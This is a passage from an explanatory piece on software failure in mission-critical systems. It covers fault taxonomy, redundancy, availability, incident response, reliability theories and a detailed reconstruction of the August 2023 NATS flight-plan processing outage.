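# Software failure in mission-critical systems and the engineers who diagnose and repair it

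## How critical software systems are built, watched and restored

A mission-critical system is one whose failure stops an organisation or a public service from doing its essential work. Banks need such systems to move payments, hospitals to call up patient records, and air traffic control centres to know which aircraft are coming and by what route. Programs handle some failures automatically, for instance by switching to a spare machine. When they can't, engineers work out what has gone wrong, get the service running again and remove the cause.

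A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly injure or kill people. In air traffic control, radar and radio are safety-critical because controllers use them to keep aircraft apart. Flight-plan processing is mission-critical because when it stops, controllers can still handle aircraft safely, but far fewer of them. The difference affects how much an operator will spend on a backup. NATS, the company that runs Britain's en-route air traffic control, uses differently written software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It ran the same program on both copies of its flight-plan processor, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

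Safety and continuous service can also conflict. A program that halts whenever its data look wrong is safer than one that keeps running, but it is out of service more often.

### From fault to failure

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" for different things. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions.

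A fault, which may be a defect in code, a wrong setting or a broken part, can lie dormant for a long time before it leads to an error and then a failure. For example, a bank might run a program each evening that sends out the standing orders due the next day. If one line of its code sets the day after 28 February to 1 March in every year, that line is the fault. It gives the right answer in ordinary years, but on the evening of 28 February in a leap year the program stores the wrong date in memory, which is the error. Customers would lose nothing if an operator corrected the date before the payments went out. The failure comes when the program sends the payments for 1 March and omits those for the 29th, because customers are then not getting the service they should.

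The failure may spread to other systems. A housing association's accounts program, for example, receives no rent on the 29th and sends arrears letters to tenants. Avižienis and colleagues describe the failure of one system as an external fault for the next, which starts the chain again. Engineers usually see a failure first, perhaps two or three systems away from the original fault, and have to work backwards.

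This fault is at least easy to reproduce, because it appears every time the clock is set to the right evening. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults solid. According to them, most faults that remain in large software after testing are elusive, meaning they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and incoming requests.

### Spares and ways back

Redundancy means having more components than the system needs when everything works. In the simplest arrangement, a standby machine takes over automatically when the main machine fails, a process called failover. Two identical machines protect well against hardware failure because disks and power supplies mostly fail independently. Identical copies can also help with elusive software faults, because the rare conditions that trigger them may not recur on a second attempt.

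A standby computer doesn't protect the bank from this error, because it runs the same line of code on the same evening and stores the same wrong date. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables a component and its backup together. The known remedy is to have a second team write the backup program differently, but the operator then pays to develop, integrate and test two programs.

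Failover can itself fail. When a radar data link serving Newark airport failed in 2025, the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator and air traffic control operator, told senators, as reported by Claims Journal (2025). A successful failover can also hide the loss of the spare, because users notice nothing until the next fault brings the service down. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024) therefore requires a facility to send out a warning, called ATC-Alert, when it is working normally but is one failure away from being unable to provide services.

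Rollback returns a system to an earlier version or setting. Engineers often try it first because so many failures follow a recent change. If the bank's faulty line arrived with last autumn's release, going back to the summer release takes it out of use. Rollback does not recall payments already sent. It also may not end the failure, even if it removes the trigger. In a metastable failure, an overload sustains itself after the event that started it has ended, for example because customers' programs keep resending unanswered requests.

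Engineers therefore distinguish between mitigation and repair. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not the fault remains. At the bank, an engineer could enter the correct date by hand and send the missing payments. Repair permanently removes the fault and the damage it left. Here that means correcting the line of code and making sure that the payments for 1 March, which went out a day early, are not sent again.

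Self-repair is the restoration of service without a person choosing or approving the action, so it includes mitigation as well as repair. Ordinary failover is a narrow form of it. An AI operations agent, a program built on a language model that can read data about a running system and act on that system, could perform a much wider form. What counts as part of the "self" depends partly on definition. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance from maintenance by whether an outside agent, such as a technician or test equipment, takes part, but note that a larger system that includes the technician can count as tolerating its own faults.

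### Availability

Availability is the fraction of time for which a system delivers its service. Over the years a system alternates between working and not working. Let MTBF, the mean time between failures, be the average length of a working spell, and MTTR, the mean time to restore, the average length of an interruption. One full cycle lasts MTBF + MTTR, and the system works for the MTBF part of it, so:

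availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A system that works for 1,000 hours on average and then takes one hour to restore has an availability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Availability rises to about 99.95% if the average working time doubles (2,000/2,001) or the restoration time halves (1,000/1,000.5). By this formula, restoring service twice as fast improves availability exactly as much as failing half as often.

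Engineers count availability in "nines", and each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime by a factor of ten. The yearly figures below match those in Google's *Availability Table* and *Embracing Risk*, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Availability | Downtime per year | Average time to restore, if the system fails four times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 2 hours 11 minutes |
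| 99.99% | 52.56 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 79 seconds |

An engineer can wake up, log in and investigate in two hours but not in 79 seconds, so a service with a target of five nines has to fail very rarely or recover from most failures automatically.

An availability percentage doesn't show how often a service fails or how long each failure lasts. Osmani (2025) points out in *Service Reliability Mathematics* that one eight-hour outage and 480 one-minute outages add up to the same downtime but affect a business very differently. Google (2017) advises engineers to consider both the frequency and duration of failures when they set a target. Some part of a service spread over many data centres is nearly always working, so "up" and "down" may not be the right categories, and Google prefers to measure the share of requests that succeed. Published restoration times also need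 careful reading, because the R in MTTR can also stand for "repair" or "resolution" in some companies' figures, and a repair can come days after the service is back.

### The course of an incident

An incident is a failure, or the threat of one, that people or programs must respond to. The software engineering magazine Increment asked more than thirty companies, including Amazon, Google and Netflix, how they handled incidents, and found nearly the same procedure at all of them. Its article *What happens when the pager goes off?* (2017) divides that procedure into five steps, which can be split further into seven stages: detection, triage, diagnosis, mitigation, verification, repair and review.

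To detect failures, engineers rely on telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and request traces from a running system. When a measurement such as the number of errors crosses a preset limit, an engineer gets an alert on their phone. But telemetry covers only what somebody thought to measure. The bank might well have an alert for evenings with too few payments, but many standing orders are due on the first of the month, so the count would look normal on the night of the fault. The bank would probably learn of the failure when customers called.

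In triage, the engineer who took the alert has a few minutes to judge how serious the problem is, whom it affects and who can fix it. Companies set severity levels in advance to speed this up. Slack, which makes workplace chat software, based its levels on the number of users who could not connect. The engineer doing triage is often not the one who solves the problem. In a serious incident, an "incident commander" takes over coordination and communication so that the others can concentrate on the system.

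Engineers diagnose a failure by tracing it back to the fault that caused it. They seldom finish before mitigation starts. The companies in Increment's survey told engineers to learn just enough to choose an action that would stop the damage, and to leave the root cause for later. The chief technology officer of Datadog, a monitoring company, admitted that this goes against curious people's instincts. The trade-off is that an engineer who understands little of the fault may choose a mitigation that does nothing, and then have to return to diagnosis after losing time.

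Verification means checking that the service has returned. In 2017 people did this largely by looking at graphs. Slack's engineers compared the current number of connections with the numbers just before the incident and at the same time a day and a week earlier. Repair follows more slowly, because a hurried fix can introduce a new fault. Engineers test and release the fix with the same care as any other change. In the review, they write down what happened and agree on work to prevent it from happening again.

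Increment found that this process was almost completely manual, although the companies it surveyed had automated much of their other engineering. The survey is a useful baseline for judging later automation, but a poor guide to how those companies work now.

### Who gets the call

An on-call engineer is the person rostered to respond, on site or remotely, when a system fails. At most companies in the 2017 survey, this was a developer from the team that wrote the software, with a second engineer as backup. At Google, separate teams of "site reliability engineers" looked after the most stable products.

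An air traffic control centre cannot work that way, since it runs hundreds of systems and outside suppliers built many of them. NATS has four levels of support, which the Civil Aviation Authority's panel set out:

| Level | Who | Availability | Breadth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First responders | On site at all hours | 50 to 60 systems each |
| 2 | System experts | On site on working days; otherwise on call, within an hour of the site for critical systems | About five systems each |
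| 3 | Design experts | On request, with no roster | Very detailed knowledge of a system; may not change live systems themselves |
| 4 | The manufacturer | Through the supplier | Its own products |

Engineers at each higher level have narrower but deeper knowledge. A Level 1 engineer acknowledges the alarm, makes a first diagnosis and tries a restart, which often fixes the problem. An unfamiliar fault has to be escalated, and each escalation takes time because someone must decide to call the next engineer, find them, and wait for them to get to the site or at least to a computer.

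NATS told the panel that keeping Level 2 engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. It also doubted that these engineers would stay expert, because they learn the systems through project work and would do little of it if they mainly waited for failures. The panel accepted that round-the-clock cover might not be worth the money but recommended matching cover to the busy periods of air traffic.

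### Controllers and engineers

When air traffic control equipment fails, controllers keep aircraft apart with whatever still works, while a separate group of engineers and technicians restores the equipment. In the United States, these engineers and technicians belong to a branch of the FAA that maintains more than 74,000 pieces of equipment, according to the FAA's *Technical Operations*. The FAA's *Airway Transportation Systems Specialists* puts the number of technicians at more than 4,000.

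If controllers lose radar, they can fall back on procedural control, which SKYbrary's *Procedural Control* (2025) defines as control that does not need information from a surveillance system. They work from pilots' position reports, assigned heights and time intervals, and leave much larger gaps between aircraft. This is a separate skill, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, advises that controllers generally need a procedural rating to continue providing a procedural service once they have contained a surveillance failure and made the traffic safe.

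Controllers and engineers both benefit from having fewer aircraft in the sky. If 60 aircraft an hour enter a sector and each spends 20 minutes there, the controller has 20 to watch at any moment. Cutting the flow to 15 an hour reduces that number to five, which a person might manage with degraded equipment. The reduction takes 20 minutes because the aircraft already inside still have to fly out. Engineers can then restart and test machines without every minute of delay adding to the danger. In May 2025, for instance, the FAA slowed traffic at Newark while it checked that its backups were working, according to CNN's *Another equipment outage impacts flights at Newark Liberty International Airport*.

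A ground stop reduces air traffic by holding aircraft on the ground while those in the air continue. It can apply to every departure for one airport, to flights entering one block of airspace, or to a type of aircraft. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* lists a facility's inability to provide services among the reasons for using one, alongside severe weather and closed runways. Few measures are more restrictive, so managers must consider milder ones first. A facility may order a local stop if the effects lie within its own area and it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. The national command centre orders wider stops. Aircraft under a ground stop may leave only with the approval of whoever ordered it.

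European controllers more often limit departures by giving each flight a slot, and staff can raise or lower the rate as conditions change. Neither method applies to aircraft that have already taken off, and European slots do not bind flights from other continents. Some traffic will therefore keep arriving for hours, and controllers need a way to handle it from the first minute of the failure.

The two groups have to agree on when to let traffic back. In the United States, the facility's air traffic manager chairs a crisis response team, and when equipment is the cause, the manager of the technical support centre must co-chair it. The team estimates how long restoration will take on a four-point scale, from "uncertain" to a month or longer. The FAA expects most first estimates to be "uncertain". Traffic returns in steps after the equipment is working again. In Britain in August 2023, NATS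 lifted its last restriction more than three and a half hours after automatic processing of flight plans had resumed.

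## Theories of why complex systems fail and why people are left with the hard cases

Several theories explain why experienced people can know so little at the start of a failure that their first estimate of restoration time is usually "uncertain". Most come from nuclear power, process plants and medicine and are based largely on cases, so not every claim carries over to software.

### Normal accidents

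In 1979 much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on the accident. According to his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, four things had failed. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling, which made things worse.

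Perrow traced such accidents to two properties, and *When accidents are normal* quotes the definitions from his book. Interactive complexity means that a component can affect others outside the normal sequence of production, whether or not anyone designed it to. Tight coupling means that two parts have no slack or buffer between them, so what happens in one directly affects the other. The bank's leap-year fault illustrates both. A housing association's rent ledger depends on the bank's calendar code, though the people who write the ledger don't think about that code. The two systems are tightly coupled if the association's computer posts arrears letters the same night. Having a clerk read the letters first adds some slack and may stop the error from going further.

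A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks people can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can stand in for an absent one. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that some combination of small failures in such a plant will eventually get past the safeguards, however hard people try. He called such an accident "normal" because it is an inescapable part of the system, though he accepted that it may be very rare.

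Perrow's theory covers only these system accidents, not the far more common and preventable ones in which a component simply fails. He put Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the preventable group. By the same standard, an outage caused by one careless change isn't a normal accident, even if the system is very complex.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test. He placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling by judgement, and almost any large system looks complex after an accident. He made a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant without checking for plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

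### Organisations that seldom fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations of that kind. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts examined flight operations on aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). La Porte and Consolini (1991) drew on the group's work on carriers, a Californian power grid and the FAA's air traffic control. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, these organisations ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theory predicted. The group credited training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld later proposed a mechanism, "collective mindfulness". Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes it as an account of what people in such organisations do from moment to moment.

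Perrow replied that separation rules and narrow routes had made air traffic control less tightly coupled than it used to be. This conveniently puts a difficult case outside his theory, but it has some merit, because controllers can create slack on demand by ordering a ground stop. The Berkeley research also used "reliability" to mean freedom from accidents. Controllers could lose flight-plan processing for hours, keep every aircraft apart and still count as highly reliable, so the findings provide little evidence about availability.

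According to Perrow, who was a party to the argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Roberts later conceded in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group had studied subunits, which may not represent whole organisations. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a 2024 study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and practice.

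Much of the disagreement between Perrow and the Berkeley group disappears when their claims are stated exactly, because both can be true. Perrow held that the rate of system accidents can't reach zero, and the Berkeley group held that good organisation can make accidents very rare.

### Faults that are always there

Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, started with hospitals and drew broader conclusions about complex systems. His paper *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that hazardous systems acquire many layers of defence, so a catastrophe seldom results from a single fault and usually requires several together. Because each fault does little harm alone, people treat it as minor, and finding and removing all of them would cost too much. New technology and new working habits keep adding more. A complex system therefore always contains faults, which Cook called "latent failures",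 and always runs partly broken.

Software fits this description well. The bank's faulty line could go unnoticed for more than three years, and the FAA's ATC-Alert is meant for facilities that are partly broken in this way.

Cook also claims that people continually keep such systems working. They move load away from weak components, prepare ways to retreat and watch for early signs of trouble. Most of these adjustments are routine, but a few are new. Cook concludes that operators "create safety from moment to moment" and that they need experience of failure to know where the limits are.

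This claim has much less evidence behind it, because Cook's essay is a few pages of numbered assertions with almost no data. When a system runs for a year without trouble, the reason may be its operators or its spare components. Cook credited both and offered no way to separate their effects. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* had taken nearly the opposite view in 1981, arguing that people can't understand these accidents while they are happening, so what operators do is "often irrelevant". Yet in Perrow's later account, the whole core could have melted if a newcomer hadn't arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what the others had missed. That is one case, but it comes from the accident on which he based his theory. Field studies of engineers at work are a better test.

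Cook also rejected the search for a "root cause", because every accident has several contributors and the same combination is very unlikely to recur. This goes too far for software, since the leap-year fault will return every four years until somebody corrects the line of code.

### The ironies of automation

Cook also argues that technology that removes small, frequent failures can introduce large, rare ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the effect on operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers process plants and flight decks. The paper begins with designers who see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". These remaining tasks, which nobody has planned as a job, amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

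Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth moves. One who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy handling. Diagnosis also suffers, because people retain knowledge of a plant by applying that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire them.

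Even an expert needs to know what the system is doing now. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm hasn't had that preparation and must either act on very little information or spend time gathering more.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. After about half an hour, people can no longer keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers add alarms for this reason, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check those decisions in real time.

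Simulators can't fully prepare operators, since no one can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge recommended that operators practise general problem-solving strategies instead of memorising responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge still thought that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. The experiments she reviewed gave mixed results on automation. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead when the autopilot was flying. A third found that a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

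Later evidence supports the general pattern. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted, though case studies can't show how common they are. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a very large cloud company, reports that automatic safeguards prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures there. As Bainbridge would have predicted, a rare class remains in which the system stays degraded.

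Bainbridge's argument about fading skill applies less well to software. Many on-call engineers write and change the software they maintain, so they practise reading and diagnosing it on ordinary days. Telemetry also lets them reconstruct the past hour, although that takes time. The argument is stronger where responders mainly wait, and NATS gave this as one of its objections to round-the-clock cover.

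### When the backup has the same fault

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail at the same moment as the main system. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. That calculation made N-version programming attractive. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority result.

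In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

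Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher.

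The shared faults came from programmers misunderstanding the problem in the same ways. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people get them wrong in similar ways.

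The result angered supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avižienis, the first author of the definitions of fault and failure given earlier, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programs were classroom work, too small and too little tested, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

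Knight and Leveson answered that two different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, so their critics' count of identical faults had not tested independence. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics then tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected independence. Its study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is the strongest answer to the charge of poor method.

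Knight and Leveson therefore won the argument about independence. Diverse programs can still help, and they never denied it. According to the figures in their reply, one of their programs failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, which made the vote between 15 and 20 times better. If the failures had been independent, at least two of the three programs would have failed together, causing the vote to fail, on only about one input in a million. An operator who pays for a second, different program gets a real improvement, but a much smaller one than they would expect from multiplying the programs' failure rates.

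Cost has always limited N-version programming, but language models have now made extra versions cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of interest for that reason. Programs from the same model may well share its mistakes, so researchers need to return to the 1986 question of whether separately written versions fail independently.

### Overload that feeds itself

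A system can fail even when none of its components is defective. Bronson and colleagues defined one such failure, the metastable failure, in 2021, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extended their account. A service is in a vulnerable state when it can handle its normal load but could not recover from a large enough disturbance. A trigger, such as a surge in demand or a brief loss of capacity, overloads the service, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

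The most common sustaining effect is the retry. Take a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A brief fault makes every request time out. The customers' programs send each request again, up to three times, so every new request now produces four:

700 × (1 + 3) = 2,800 requests a second

When the fault ends, the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but 2,800 are arriving. Only 700 of these are new, a rate that has stayed constant throughout and is well within capacity. The rest are retries. The queue grows, and by the time the service reaches a request, the program that sent it has timed out and sent it again, so the service is running at full capacity to produce responses that no program is still waiting for.

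Let *C* be the capacity, *r* the number of retries and *d* the new demand. A healthy service stays healthy while *d* is below *C*. An overloaded one recovers only when *d* × (1 + *r*) is below *C*, so with retries unchanged *d* must fall below 1,000 / 4, or 250 a second. Anywhere between 250 and 1,000 the same demand can go with a healthy service or a collapsed one, depending on what happened earlier. (The calculation assumes that every attempt times out during the overload. If some succeed, fewer retries follow and recovery is easier.)

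By the same formula, engineers can restore the service by turning away nearly two-thirds of new requests until the queue clears, or by finding capacity for more than 2,800 requests a second. If they can switch off retries, the load drops back to 700 requests a second and the service recovers without losing any new requests. Fixing the original fault doesn't help because it has already gone.

Operators accept this risk because running close to the limit saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can answer.

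Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to see whether such failures happen outside the laboratory. They found 21, though some were judgement calls because the reports gave little detail. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers recovered from over 55% by shedding load. The search shows that the mechanism is real and can be very damaging, but it can't be used to estimate how common the mechanism is among failures in general, because companies mainly publish reports on severe outages.

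Researchers still disagree about how to describe metastable failure. Brooker (2021) welcomed the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers had long known of similar problems. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom and that the fault is a cycle in which each component's corrective response to a shock destabilizes another component. In one gaming company's system, the number of active servers swung up and down without the usual kind of overload.

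Farahbakhsh and colleagues' account leads to different remedies. They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. It recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog grew without limit. They could prevent this by making clients wait longer before each successive retry, or by having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoided the extra waiting. They also redesigned the gaming company's server manager and proved that it would return to a stable state after any shock of a specified kind.

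### Who can resolve an unforeseen failure

A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and no team can test them all under every load. Some faults will survive any realistic testing, as they did in 21 of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. A retry storm can start even when every component works as designed. Engineers should therefore expect failures that nobody foresaw, including some that the automatic safeguards can't handle or make worse.

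The frequency of these accidents has to be estimated by counting past ones, because complexity and coupling do not by themselves give a rate. In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at nuclear plants within five years, and sixteen was also the number he had counted up to then.

The theories also do not establish that only a person could resolve the hard cases. If normal accidents are as baffling as Perrow thought, they baffle people too. The tasks in Bainbridge's argument fall to people because designers have not found a way to automate them, and those tasks change as engineers learn more. Once researchers had explained the retry storm, for example, engineers could build services in which it never starts. A failure that nobody has yet explained requires a response that no designer wrote down in advance. In 1983 only a person could work out such a response,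 and neither Bainbridge nor Cook had any reason to compare people with a machine that might.

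## Air traffic control failures in Britain and the United States

Britain lost automatic processing of flight plans in August 2023, and the United States held departures nationwide in January 2023 and again in November 2026. Officials investigated all three failures. Such investigators work from logs, recordings and interviews, and can sometimes show to the minute how a failure got past the safeguards and what engineers tried next. The British record is by far the most complete, because both NATS and an independent panel set up by the Civil Aviation Authority investigated. Evidence on the American failures comes mainly from FAA statements and testimony to Congress, and the parties to the latest one still disagree about its cause.

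### A valid flight plan in Britain

An airline crossing European airspace files a flight plan with Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates Europe's air traffic. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a European format, adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and sends the result to each country on the way. At the NATS control centre in Swanwick, Hampshire, a program called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route and passes it to the system that supplies data to controllers' screens. FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 plans in a busy hour.

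At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, this program received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline had filed it correctly. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel traced what the program did with it:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It looked for the point where the aircraft would leave, accepting only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the two likeliest candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because neither was in the original.
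3. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the program accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The program now had an aircraft leaving British airspace long before it arrived there. It disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers intended, to avoid passing on false data.

The standby processor took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

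The two processors were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. This separation protected against hardware failure, but not against a common-mode failure, in which the same cause disables both processors. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, both said the standby was mainly intended to cover hardware failure. Frequentis told the panel that, with hindsight, the designers should have stopped the standby from receiving data that had just disabled the main processor.

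NATS stressed how unlikely the event was. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another one, but NATS listed six conditions that a flight plan had to meet to cause the failure, including one duplicate on each side of British airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan. The processor had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering that combination. NATS and Frequentis concluded that nobody could reasonably have found it by testing.

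That conclusion looks weaker given the fault's history. While designing the processor, NATS had written a guide that described how to handle duplicate codes, but Frequentis left that logic out of the program. In June 2024, ten months after the failure, NATS ran the Los Angeles plan through the original 2018 software, which did not fail. The old version had a separate check that detected a nonsensical route, sent that one plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the rest. Frequentis had rewritten much of the program in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. Only some of the 15 million plans had therefore passed through the version that failed. Keeping a general check for impossible routes, and testing that it still worked, would have been enough to prevent the failure without anyone having to foresee the Devil's Lake case.

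The discovery also bears on a dispute between NATS and the panel over whether the program should have stopped at all. NATS defended the design, saying that the program couldn't tell whether one plan or many were affected, and couldn't hand the plan to staff because the error prevented it from finishing its checks. The panel thought the program should have quarantined the plan and kept running. The 2018 version had done almost exactly that, so the panel was right that it was possible.

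### Six hours to restore the processor

The panel's timeline gives the main steps on the day. As described earlier, the support levels run from first responders at Level 1 to the manufacturer at Level 4.

| Time | Since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both processors stop |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | A Level 1 engineer tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | Level 1 calls the Level 2 engineer, who is on call at home |
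| 10:12 | 1:40 | Remote attempts have failed, and the Level 2 engineer agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The Level 2 engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NATS contacts the Level 3 engineer, and full hardware restarts begin |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The Level 3 engineer calls Frequentis |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | Frequentis explains how to isolate the problem message |
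| 13:26 | 4:54 | Test plans go through |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last flight restriction ends |

The restarts failed because of a second system, the message switch that receives plans from Eurocontrol and forwards them to the processor. The switch keeps each plan at the front of a "pending" queue until the processor acknowledges it. The processor had stopped before acknowledging the Los Angeles plan, so every time engineers restarted and reconnected it, the switch sent the same plan and the processor stopped again.

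An operator had followed the standard procedure and set up a "pause" queue, which holds back new messages. The Los Angeles plan was already in the pending queue, where the pause had no effect, but staff believed that the switch was sending nothing. According to NATS, they therefore ruled out a single bad flight plan, which was the actual cause, and looked for a more complicated fault inside the processor. The processor's log did not reveal the mistake, since its brief entry recorded that the processor had stopped but did not identify the plan.

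The Level 2 engineer's drive to Swanwick has attracted the most comment. The engineer had to go there because NATS did not allow Level 1 engineers to restart the hardware on their own, and nobody could do it remotely. The drive took an hour and 35 minutes in heavy traffic. However, the restart could not have worked, because the plan was still waiting in the switch. NATS calculated that without the drive, and with everything else unchanged, engineers would have had the solution at 11:23 instead of 12:58, which is still after Eurocontrol announced the restrictions at 10:45.

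NATS lost more time by waiting for one level of support to finish before calling the next. It could have contacted the Level 3 engineer during the drive. The incident team discussed doing so at 10:58 but didn't make the call until 55 minutes later. NATS found that when people on the team's calls suggested bringing in senior engineers or the supplier, colleagues acknowledged the suggestion but stayed absorbed in the technical problem. No one person was in charge of the whole response, and engineers had no single document listing which suppliers provided support and how to reach them.

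Once Frequentis joined, it needed only 19 minutes to mitigate the failure. Its engineers had built both the processor and the switch and knew how the two worked together, whereas the NATS experts knew each system separately. The Frequentis engineers saw from the logs that the processor was repeatedly receiving the same message, and told the switch operator to move the pending messages into a separate queue. No one yet knew what was wrong with the flight plan, and the full diagnosis came later.

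The login problem followed. The processor ran on a pair of servers, only one of which held the password database. Engineers happened to start the other server first, and it rejected the Level 2 engineer's correct password because it had no way to check passwords. NATS says this partly explains the 26-minute gap between the switch being ready and the processor running. Testing took another hour before automatic processing resumed.

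Of the 355 minutes without automatic processing, 247 (70%) passed before the call to Frequentis. Finding the mitigation with the supplier's help took 19 minutes (5%), and restarting and testing took the remaining 89 (25%). If NATS had called Frequentis at 10:12, when the remote attempts had run out, and the later steps had taken just as long, processing would have resumed at noon, almost two and a half hours earlier. This estimate is optimistic because Frequentis said that the earlier checks by NATS engineers had helped it eliminate several causes quickly, and part of the restart might still have had to wait for the Level 2 engineer.

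NATS counted staff following the escalation procedures as a positive outcome, while the panel listed the same procedures among the reasons the failure lasted so long. Both judgments are fair, since the engineers were following their employer's instructions. NATS also warned against calling suppliers immediately in every incident, because its own engineers would lose experience and the suppliers might become slower to respond.

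### Safe aircraft and stranded passengers

Controllers still had their information at 08:32, because their main system stores flight plans for the next four hours, and radar and radio were working normally. But stored plans go out of date when aircraft leave late or change speed, height or route. Staff had to type in the changes by hand at seven terminals. All the messages came through one printer, in a format that staff had to translate as they typed. They could enter about 60 plans an hour.

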